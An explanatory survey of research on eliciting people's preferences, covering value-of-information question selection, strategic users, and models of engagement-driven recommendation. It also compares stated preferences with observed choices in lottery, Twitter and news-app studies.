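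Even query iteration has to search the whole stock of items at every round. Vendrov and colleagues represent each item as a list of numbers and at first ignore which items exist. Their method adjusts the numbers step by step to raise the EVOI, then uses one round of query iteration to turn the result into real items. It chose a slate of five from a million items in about 1 or 3 seconds, depending on the version, compared with 17.6 seconds for the greedy method. The faster method can produce worse questions. On a large collection of books, its first question had an EVOI of about 0.076 when the search began from an evenly balanced question, compared with 0.089 for other methods. It was competitive when the search began from the favourites of random users.

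Vendrov and colleagues also adapt the method to questions about a few attributes, such as whether someone prefers comedy or drama. These are easier to answer than a choice between two films the person hasn't seen. But the method relies on the person treating everything else about the films as equal, and someone who likes only old comedies may not.

### Systems that write the options or the questions

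The same approach can work when a system composes options for one person. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies it to people denied something, such as a loan, by an automated system. Its method, PEAR, generates plans that would reverse the decision, such as earning a degree and then finding a better-paid job. The person chooses among a few plans with a high EUS, and PEAR updates its estimate of how hard each step is for them. After a few choices, its plans require up to 50% less effort from the person than plans from methods that ignore individual preferences.

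Most of the recent systems that use language models ask questions in words instead. In *Value of Information* (2026), a model writes a multiple-choice question about one aspect of a traveller's preferences to help choose between three flights. *BED-LLM* (2025) selects questions by the expected information in their answers. Its test used 200 written profiles of film tastes, with a language model answering as each person. The films it recommended got higher ratings than those from a model whose questions were guided only by a prompt.

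An answer can be informative without improving a recommendation. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions for investors by how much the answers should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of all available portfolios. A question can therefore score well by settling the order of two portfolios that the investor would never buy. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about the investor's priorities. It can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, say which of two attributes matters more, or confirm a rule, and it also interprets free text. With simulated investors, it made better early recommendations than previous methods, but mixing question types made later ones less stable. *VISTA* (2026) has a narrower aim, picking survey questions that should help predict a person's answers to certain other questions. It stops when the expected benefit of the best remaining question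 is only a small fraction of the first question's.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) judge questions by how much they are expected to improve the final result. In their system, REVOIR, a language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each candidate question, the system simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its best response would then be. It asks only if the expected result, minus the burden on the user of reading and answering, is better than the expected result of acting at once.

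REVOIR also takes into account the information it would gain by acting and being corrected. In a question-answering test where users could correct a reply, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. In a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Asking every time did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR. General-purpose reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to reason, so longer reasoning does not replace estimating how useful an answer would be.

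The cost of a question can decide whether asking makes sense at all. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a reply with n yes-or-no features that the user cares about. The system asks about k of them and guesses the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's utility is:

U = n − k − B

Each question therefore carries the same penalty as one wrong guess. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer also helps with other features, because even a coin toss on a single feature would be wrong only half the time. For example, learning that a letter is for a child might settle its length, vocabulary and tone. If each of those would otherwise be a coin toss, one question prevents an average of 1.5 mistakes. The study also considers other ratios of penalty to benefit.

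The tests of BED-LLM, GUIDE and REVOIR all used simulated users, which have a fixed profile for the system to discover and no reason to mislead it.

### People who choose with later options in mind

People may know that a system is learning from them and choose in ways that influence what it offers next. Suppose a traveller who wants quiet is planning three trips, and the assistant proposes C, which is worth 7 to the traveller. The traveller expects that accepting will bring C on every trip, for a total of 21. Declining gives 3 now, but the traveller expects the assistant to then offer A, worth 10 on each of the two later trips, for a total of 23. If the traveller declines for this reason, an assistant that assumes the choice was only about the current trip will wrongly conclude that C is worth less than 3.

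Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call such behaviour strategic in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. People can be strategic without being in conflict with themselves, as the traveller above has consistent goals and pursues them over several trips. A naive user instead reacts in whatever way is best at that moment, so their behaviour should not depend on how they think the algorithm works or whether they expect more recommendations.

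The researchers tested both predictions with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the results of 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Everyone listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the first session, the researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third nothing about the algorithm.

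People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered more than listening time gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes in the second session, compared with 6.4 among those who believed the opposite. The group without information was about three away from each. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on other controls. The songs did not depend on anyone's behaviour, so differences in the songs offered cannot explain these results.

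Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, because behaviour also changed in ways the instructions hadn't mentioned. For example, people told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes. People who expected recommendations did not respond more strongly to information about the algorithm, which is harder to explain because they had more reason to use it. Some of the extra activity may have come from greater interest in the task.

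The researchers also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour on the platforms they normally use, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied considerably between sessions. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love punk and wanted to hear similar bands. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts so that a passing interest won't affect their recommendations.

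Strategic behaviour can help a system as well as mislead it. Extra likes and dislikes from people who want better recommendations may be useful evidence if the system doesn't treat them as signs of greater enthusiasm. Cen and colleagues describe a company that tests a new algorithm and finds that likes increase. Users might prefer the new recommendations, or they might like them less and be clicking more often to correct them.

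How much a person can gain by misleading a system depends partly on the slate. If the assistant shows A and B, a traveller who wants quiet and so prefers A can choose it and get A now, and probably again next time. Choosing B would only bring more of B, so the traveller has no reason to hide a taste for quiet. Viappiani and Boutilier's results imply that when the system assumes error-free choices, whichever option a person picks from the best slate is also the system's best next recommendation. But someone who would enjoy one cat video and doesn't want a feed full of them still has a reason to scroll past it.

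## Choices a person would not endorse

The methods described so far assume that a person's choices, apart from noise, follow a ranking that the person stands by. But someone who doesn't want a feed full of cat videos may watch the first one despite having a reason to scroll past it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions the assumption with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps before noticing. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl, and the guest may have loved the crisps and want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

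### From "she chose it" to "she wants it"

A host who refills the bowl because the guest emptied it is relying on four premises:

1. She took the crisps when she could have left them.
2. Taking them shows that she ranked eating above stopping.
3. She would endorse that ranking on reflection.
4. The next bowl will be worth as much to her as the last.

The first premise is true in the sense that nobody forced her, but someone who eats while talking may hardly be choosing. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) makes the same point about video. He imagines skipping one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He might want more videos like the second, have no preference between the two, or think both are a waste of time. He might have hated the second, or not have watched it because his spouse was talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds cannot distinguish these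 cases.

The second premise requires the person to compare the options. If the guest reaches for the bowl out of habit, she never weighs eating against stopping. Stopping, the outside option, is then like the pack of peanuts that the supermarket buyer failed to notice.

The third premise can fail even when she does compare. She may want another crisp and also wish that she didn't. Brown takes this distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who called a desire about another desire a second-order desire. The economist Amartya Sen argued that choices alone do not reveal such attitudes. Brown gives the example of an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette and can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

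The fourth premise can fail without any inner conflict, because the guest may simply be full.

All four premises are more plausible when the bowl holds salad, and a host who keeps refilling it will rarely be making a mistake. Whether the argument works therefore depends on which food is being offered.

### A model with two systems

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the example into a model of someone looking at posts or videos one after another. The person has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". The names come from psychology, but the model does not depend on a particular theory of the mind. It has four quantities:

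- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- W is the value of what the person could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. The person then goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave.

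Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If an item does not appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether to stay.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, system 2 would like to leave but has to wait for an item that doesn't appeal to system 1. This takes p/(1 − p) more items on average, each costing W. Adding the phases gives:

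expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform, taking its own weakness into account. If the expected utility is negative, the person does not visit, and both session length and utility are zero.

The table compares three kinds of content with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Utility |
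|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from three items to five. With the second kind of content, the person gets four items they want (a gain of 8) and one they don't (a loss of 1). With the third, they get two items they want (a gain of 4), followed by three they don't (a loss of 3). A company that compared session lengths in an experiment would see the same improvement in both cases.

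Some evidence suggests that the length of a session is a poor guide to how people feel about it. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a study of 86,402 sessions of app use in which length did not predict how meaningful or how problematic a session felt. Whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit was a better predictor.

### When the platform means well

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only aim is to make its users better off, so their calculations don't involve advertising or profit. The platform goes wrong because it can observe how long people stay but not how much they value their time there, and it treats time spent as a measure of value. If system 1 did not influence their choices, this would often be reasonable, since people would stay only while they wanted to.

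This problem would remain under a different owner or business model. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser add-on that reorders a feed purely for the user's benefit. If it can learn only from the user's activity, it too will favour whatever holds the user's attention. Collecting more of the same kind of data may not help. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn how people react rather than what they think on reflection.

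### Why people suddenly quit

Suppose the platform keeps making its content more moreish, with q fixed at 0.5 and the other values as before.

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Engagement triples as the person's utility falls to zero, and then the person leaves for good. At p = 0.81, a visit would have an expected utility of −0.26, so system 2 avoids the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero utility. They connect this result with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

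In a real population, people would quit at different points because they have different things to do with their time. Suppose one user has W = 1 and another has W = 1.5. When p is 0.5, both visit for an average of three items. When p rises to 0.75, the first user stays for five items and the second stops coming. The average session grows from three items to five, but total engagement falls from six items to five. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms also track how many people visit and how often, because longer sessions with fewer visitors are a sign of moreish content.

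### What the available content decides

A platform selects content by features such as topic or format. These features determine v, q and p together, so the platform can't set the three values directly. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the content manifold. Its shape determines whether pursuing engagement helps or harms the user.

More moreish content may also be more enjoyable on reflection, as a well-told story often is. Suppose an item's value is 3 + 2p, with q and W unchanged. Utility then rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, while the session grows from two items to three. Beyond that point, utility falls while engagement keeps rising. The longest sessions, of about 9.5 items, occur at p = 0.88, where utility is again zero. A platform that began with dull content would at first be right to pursue engagement, but it could not tell from its records of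 session length when to stop.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item. For example, suppose someone with a dripping tap spends time worth 1 on each video they watch. One clear video worth 5 would give them a net gain of 4. A series of four videos worth 1.5 each would keep them watching four times as long for a net gain of only 2. This can happen even when p is zero, so engagement can mislead a platform even when the user has perfect self-control.

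They also show that maximising engagement reduces the user's utility only slightly if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every value lies within 0.05 of 3, and the best content for the user gives sessions of five items. Their theorem then limits the loss to about 0.66, out of a utility of roughly 10.

A break reminder can help a platform find out which kind of content it has. If many people leave straight after a reminder, they were probably staying on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item with low moreishness and little value that barely reduces system 2's interest. Suppose a reminder with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 0.9 replaces one item in five. For the moreish content in the first table, utility rises from 1 to 1.8 and the session shrinks from 5 items to 3.9. For the content that stays interesting for longer,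 utility falls from 7 to 5.7 and the session length hardly changes.

A longer slate is also more likely to include something that appeals to system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, a slate of five has a 67% chance of containing at least one that does. A longer slate gives system 2 better options but fewer opportunities to choose among them. In the examples Kleinberg and colleagues calculated, the slate size with the highest engagement tended to be larger than the best size for the user, although they also found a case where it was smaller.

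### Why system 2 should count as the real self

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, but they adopt this perspective without arguing for it at length. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a similar practice in economics. Preference purification means working out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning or lapses of self-control, and treating the result as what they really prefer. They argue that this pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

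In one experiment, workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than people who chose after lunch. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week. But this doesn't show whether choosing the healthy snack or the unhealthy one is the mistake.

Their main example is Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit according to which is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do, but reasoning might still not determine how to weigh one against the other. If it doesn't, taking whichever is in front is not an error, and Joe has no hidden preference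 for the cafeteria to discover. Similarly, someone may have no settled view of how much an evening of videos is worth, in which case there is no definite v for a platform to estimate.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by arguing that it can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's preferences fit together, and so doesn't need an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the psychological objection, but consistency alone would not determine which dessert Joe should prefer.

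The two-system model is easier to defend for people who already try to resist some of their own choices. Infante and colleagues accept that it may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Some social media users behave similarly. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. 78% set binding limits without being paid to, and kept using them into the final weeks.

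The results also depend on how much system 1's enjoyment counts. The model assigns no value to items watched after system 2 has lost interest. If each were worth 0.5, the moreish content in the first table would have a utility of 2.5 instead of 1, still below the original content's 3.5. If each were worth as much as the outside activity, both kinds of content would have a utility of 4, and the extra items would do no harm. The objection to moreish content therefore depends on the judgement that those items are worth less to the person than what they would otherwise be doing.

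Behaviour can also reveal something that a person has not yet recognised. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify recommended to her. He argues that the recommendations raised the question of her sexuality but did not settle it. He also warns that people can misread such recommendations, since a system might make the same ones because of where someone lives.

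### Whether regret is more reliable than choice

People's regrets about a choice depend on when they are asked, which complicates using regret to identify unwanted choices. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that regret about choosing virtue over pleasure grows with time: the guilt of indulging fades, while the feeling of having missed out gets stronger. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) reports that when people recalled a choice between work and pleasure from the past week, they were more likely to regret choosing pleasure. For choices made more than five years earlier, more people regretted choosing work. Students said they had relaxed too much during a recent winter break but had worked too much during the previous year's.

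Anticipating regret can change what people choose. In field experiments at a shopping mall and at Thanksgiving, Keinan and Kivetz, in *Remedying Hyperopia*, found that thinking about long-term regret led people to buy pleasurable things instead of practical ones, and to spend more. A platform might therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same session depending on whether it surveyed users right afterward or years later.

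This weakens the case for treating immediate regret as conclusive, but it doesn't restore confidence in choices as evidence of what people prefer. In a manuscript of the 2006 paper, Keinan and Kivetz accept that longtime smokers and compulsive buyers are likely to regret their indulgence. They also explain long-term regret in terms of missed pleasures, such as a holiday or a party. Someone may miss a party partly because they spent the evening half-watching videos.

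### The charge of paternalism

A host who hides the crisps for a guest's own good is putting his judgement above the guest's. Infante and colleagues compare such policies with a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The child's desire for the chocolate and pleasure in eating it are both real, so the child is not making a mistake. They think that calling an adult's choices errors makes overruling those choices look more respectful than it is. They add that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

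One reply comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose work Infante and colleagues criticise. They argue that a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, so it can't avoid influencing its customers. Similarly, a platform that ranks videos has to put something first, and ranking by engagement is not neutral, since with moreish content it favours system 1 over system 2. But it doesn't follow that the company should decide what is good for people.

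The company can let users judge for themselves which of their choices they endorse, as a guest does when she asks the host to move a bowl of snacks. Some platforms let users add break reminders to their own feeds, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that growing use of these reminders would suggest that content is becoming more moreish. Brown argues that a recommender meant to serve people's second-order desires would almost certainly have to ask them what they want it to recommend.

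### Training an engagement-driven system

People can also try to influence a system that continues to maximise engagement. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when this can work. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and system 1 determines how long the person then stays. The algorithm has a model of how each type of user behaves. After each acceptance or refusal, it updates its estimate of which type this person is and recommends whatever has the highest expected engagement.

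Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose this person listens to ten tracks when the algorithm recommends the singer and five when it recommends calm music, but calm music is worth 10 to them on each occasion and the singer 8. If they always accept recommendations, an algorithm that maximizes engagement will not recommend calm music. To make calm music the more engaging recommendation, they must accept the singer less than half the time.

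Refusing the singer costs 8 now and gains 2 on each later occasion, when calm music replaces the singer. It is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead. Shirali measures this foresight by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where the person values a reward on the next occasion at γ times the same reward now. When other users' tastes pull the algorithm strongly towards the singer, a person will refuse only if:

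effective horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is the value of the better option and r(a) is the value of the more tempting one. In the example, the threshold is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 occasions. If the singer were worth 9 instead of 8, the threshold would be 10. The closer the two options are in value, the more patience it takes to get the better one.

People with longer horizons lose only a limited amount while they teach the algorithm what they want, but people with shorter horizons keep accepting the singer and lose 2 each time, so their total loss keeps growing. If enough other users want calm music and reliably refuse the singer, the algorithm may start with calm music, which makes this foresight unnecessary.

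A small, costly signal makes the task easier. Suppose the person can press a button that brings no benefit and costs 1 in effort, and that the algorithm can see this. Pressing it shows what type of user the person is, so they don't have to refuse the singer outright. They can accept just under half the time, which costs about 4 in lost enjoyment on average, plus 1 for the button. The total is 5 instead of 8, and the required horizon falls from 5 occasions to 3.5. In general, the new threshold is:

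(r(b) − (k × r(a) − c)) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here c is the cost of the signal, and k is the engagement from the better option divided by the engagement from the tempting one, or 5/10. The signal helps only if c is less than k × r(a), which is 4 in this example.

The results are purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that people know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. In the music-player experiment, some participants gave extra likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, which suggests that some people do try to train such systems. But the model also assumes that system 2 can refuse a recommendation before system 1 takes over. The party guest who eats without noticing has no chance to refuse, and she would have to remember to press a button for it to help her.

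The person's aims can also differ between sessions. Shirali notes that the listener who wants calm music at work may want the singer in the evening. An algorithm that based its evening recommendations on refusals made at work would then recommend the wrong music, even though it had correctly inferred the reason for those refusals.

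## Stated preferences compared with choices

The listener who wants calm music at work and the distracting singer in the evening could tell the music service so. The service would then not have to infer why they rejected each song, and they would not have to reject songs they enjoy to train it. But this helps only if people can describe what they want well enough for a system to act on it. Researchers have compared stated preferences with choices in lotteries, recommendations and news feeds, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

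### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled out the layover but didn't think to mention it.

To compare the two sources of information, the researchers asked 267 people in the United States to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their earlier choices in view, and made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's prompt and another received the first 13 choices, and each copy predicted the new ones. Participants could win money from lotteries the agents picked, so they had a reason to write a useful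 prompt. They did not know that the researchers would use their new choices to score the agents.

| Information the agent had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over prompts is statistically significant but small, amounting to less than half an additional correct prediction per 13 lotteries. An agent with no information about the person was already right 65% of the time, so the prompts added six percentage points and the choices added nine.

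Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Two choices from the easy questions were not enough, because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, so the answers revealed little about the individual.

The participants' prompts seem to have predicted less well because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a prompt from the same 13 choices, that prompt predicted about as well as the choices did. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. The participants used the words "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude favored "expected" and "value".

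Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Suppose someone takes $10 for certain over an 80% chance of $15, but takes a 20% chance of $15 over a 25% chance of $10. The second pair is the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, this should not change which option the person prefers, yet people often switch. The prompt "play it safe" fits the first choice but not the second. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such patterns in each person's first 13 choices. With each additional pattern, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the choices. Among people who showed none of the patterns, the two were about equally accurate.

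Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People could not tell which method worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the agents to decide for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their poor picks came from wrong expectations. A company that let customers choose between being represented by their words and by their choices could not count on them to choose well.

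### Tastes described in words

Written descriptions of people's tastes do better in recommendation. There they are usually compared with collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the records of people with similar histories. Collaborative filtering struggles with new users because they have hardly any history, a problem known as cold start. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that language models using written descriptions could compete with collaborative filtering in such cases.

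Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, argue that text is useful well beyond the cold start. They compare a record of which users interacted with which items, free-form text describing each user's preferences, and a table of features that a language model extracts from the text. Predictions from text were much better than those from collaborative filtering for users with short histories, and remained competitive as the histories grew. The table kept most of the text's predictive value in a form people can inspect. Combinations of the three did best, so the text and the interaction record must each contain information the other lacks.

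Cruz and colleagues argue that people form preferences over the features of items, not over the items. When a traveller books a rental that is both quiet and cheap, the words "I sleep badly" show why they chose it, but the booking alone does not. Lotteries have only two features, prizes and probabilities, and the 13 pairs in the other experiment were designed to separate them. Someone's clicks on three films give a recommender much less information about which features they prefer.

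*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) found that a user's reviews of particular items were more useful to a language model for predicting ratings than a general description of the user's preferences. A reviewer responds to a specific item, while the people who wrote lottery prompts had to state a rule for cases they had not yet seen.

However, a text description of someone's preferences is not always a stated preference. Claude wrote prompts from people's lottery choices, so everything personal in those prompts came from choices. The success of a written profile shows that words can describe a person's preferences, but not whether the person could have supplied those words when asked.

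### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The gap between choices and stated preferences looks different on social media feeds, which involve more temptation than lotteries or ordinary shopping. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet.

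A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether it expressed hostility towards the side they opposed.

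The chronological tweets provide a baseline because users chose those accounts themselves. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order, so only the difference between the chronological and ranked sets can come from the ranking. The table gives that difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely the chronological tweets varied.

| Effect of engagement ranking | Difference |
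|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet chosen by the algorithm angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed.

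These figures alone don't show that the algorithm was failing users, who might have picked the angriest tweets themselves if they could choose each tweet in their feeds. Milli and colleagues therefore needed to ask users what they wanted to see, and users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with the chronological feed, which is usually read as a revealed preference for engagement ranking.

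The researchers also built a third timeline from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline, but it may also have reinforced views the user already held. Users who prefer less hostile tweets may also prefer tweets they agree with. The researchers built this timeline only by reordering tweets they had already collected, so it doesn't show what would happen if a platform ranked everything by stated preference and people changed what they posted in response.

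### Young adults' feeds and a news app

A smaller study suggests that the side effect is not inevitable. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage significantly more with the reliable ones.

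The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who did not have one. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet, since a person only had to engage with low-quality news and give that category at most one coin. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so a single careless like on low-quality news could be enough to meet the test.

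In interviews, the participants chose one of three imaginary users and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. Their arrangements were less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than random arrangements were. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and most found their own feeds more satisfying. Their feeds also mixed political views about as much as the engagement-ranked feed did. That is encouraging, but people may find it easier to put opposing views in someone else's feed than to read those views themselves.

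Four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement-ranked feed. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task like a company trying to keep users on its site. The other two wanted the feed to be educational and trustworthy but did not know which sources were reliable, and ended up favouring eye-catching posts.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compares stated interests with clicks on a much larger scale, using six months of records from a mobile news app. For 77% of the 698 users, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests. A few popular categories match almost anyone, so swapping the users' lists of interests at random still gave 62% agreement, and drawing lists of the same length according to each category's popularity gave 55%.

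Park's second measure counts the categories that appear in both a user's stated interests and their three most-clicked categories, then divides by the number that appear in either. Someone who names politics, science and sport but mostly clicks on politics, crime and celebrities has one category in common out of five, a score of 0.2. The median score was also 0.2, and the average was 0.23, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 by chance.

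A score this low doesn't mean people misreport their interests. A reader who names eight categories and clicks on only three of them scores at most 0.38, even if every click is within those eight. Many users had also clicked very little, and the average rose to 0.31 among those with at least ten clicks. The clicks also partly reflect what the app showed people. About 65% came from headline sections, and of the clicks Park could compare with that day's personalised recommendations, only 11% were on recommended articles. Someone who opens the day's biggest story from the top of the screen may have no special interest in its category.

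### Why the findings seem to clash

Ellis and Huang found that choices represent people slightly better than statements do, while the Twitter study found that a system built on choices serves people tweets they say they don't want. Both findings can be right, because Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment scored an agent by whether it predicted further choices, and the Twitter study scored a feed by what users said about it.

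A person might open 80% of the angry political posts they see and say every time that they want no more of them. A system that uses their past clicks predicts that they want another such post, while one that uses their past answers predicts that they don't.

| System | Right about the next click | Right about the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from clicks | 80% | 0% |
| Learns from answers | 20% | 100% |

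Each system performs better on the measure that resembles its own data. Neither column shows what the person would endorse on reflection, and no amount of further data of either kind would show this.

The same limit applies to the work of Cruz and colleagues. When text predicts as well as a record of interactions, a company learns that it can replace the record with text, but not whether the interactions were good for the people who made them. If a written profile accurately captured someone's habit of opening angry posts, it would predict their choices well, and a system using it would recommend more angry posts.

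This matters less for lotteries, since few people feel that a choice between two small gambles went against their better judgement. Ellis and Huang point out that when people are impatient or want to look good, their true preferences may be unclear, which makes it hard to evaluate an agent. Kleinberg and colleagues model one such case, in which a person has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self.

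Another possible test is to show people the results and let them judge. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked people to describe in their own words how they felt about roles they might be assigned. A language model turned the descriptions into utilities, which the researchers used to allocate the roles. In a follow-up experiment, participants preferred these matches to those from simpler methods when competition for roles was high. This tests the whole process, from description to assignment, without assuming that a later choice reveals a person's true preferences. It still relies on what people say they prefer, but they are judging a specific result.

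### Where reports go wrong

The lottery prompts show that vagueness is a weakness of stated preferences. People leave out conditions they take for granted, such as a tolerable layover, and use words that fit several rules. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* proposes that the model interview the person, because people find it hard to articulate "nebulous preferences" or to foresee unusual cases. In an interview, the model can ask about layovers before the agent buys a non-refundable ticket.

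People also want to look good, so a Twitter user who enjoys seeing opponents insulted may not admit it in a survey, especially one that has also asked how hostile each tweet was. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this by having participants design a feed for somebody else. But participants are then answering what people ought to see rather than what they want to see themselves, and the answers may differ even when everyone is honest. Stated preferences are more convincing when people give something up to act on them. The phone users who set themselves limits that were hard to override, for example, were not just trying to impress a researcher.

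Stating preferences takes effort, so no one will rate every post in a feed, and a person's rating of one post may be little help in predicting whether they will like the next. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, note that on platforms that let people build their own feeds, only a small fraction do. Surveys within a feed are usually too sparse and too general to model one person's tastes. The users who fill in settings may also differ from those who don't, so a platform that learned mainly from them would serve an unusual minority.

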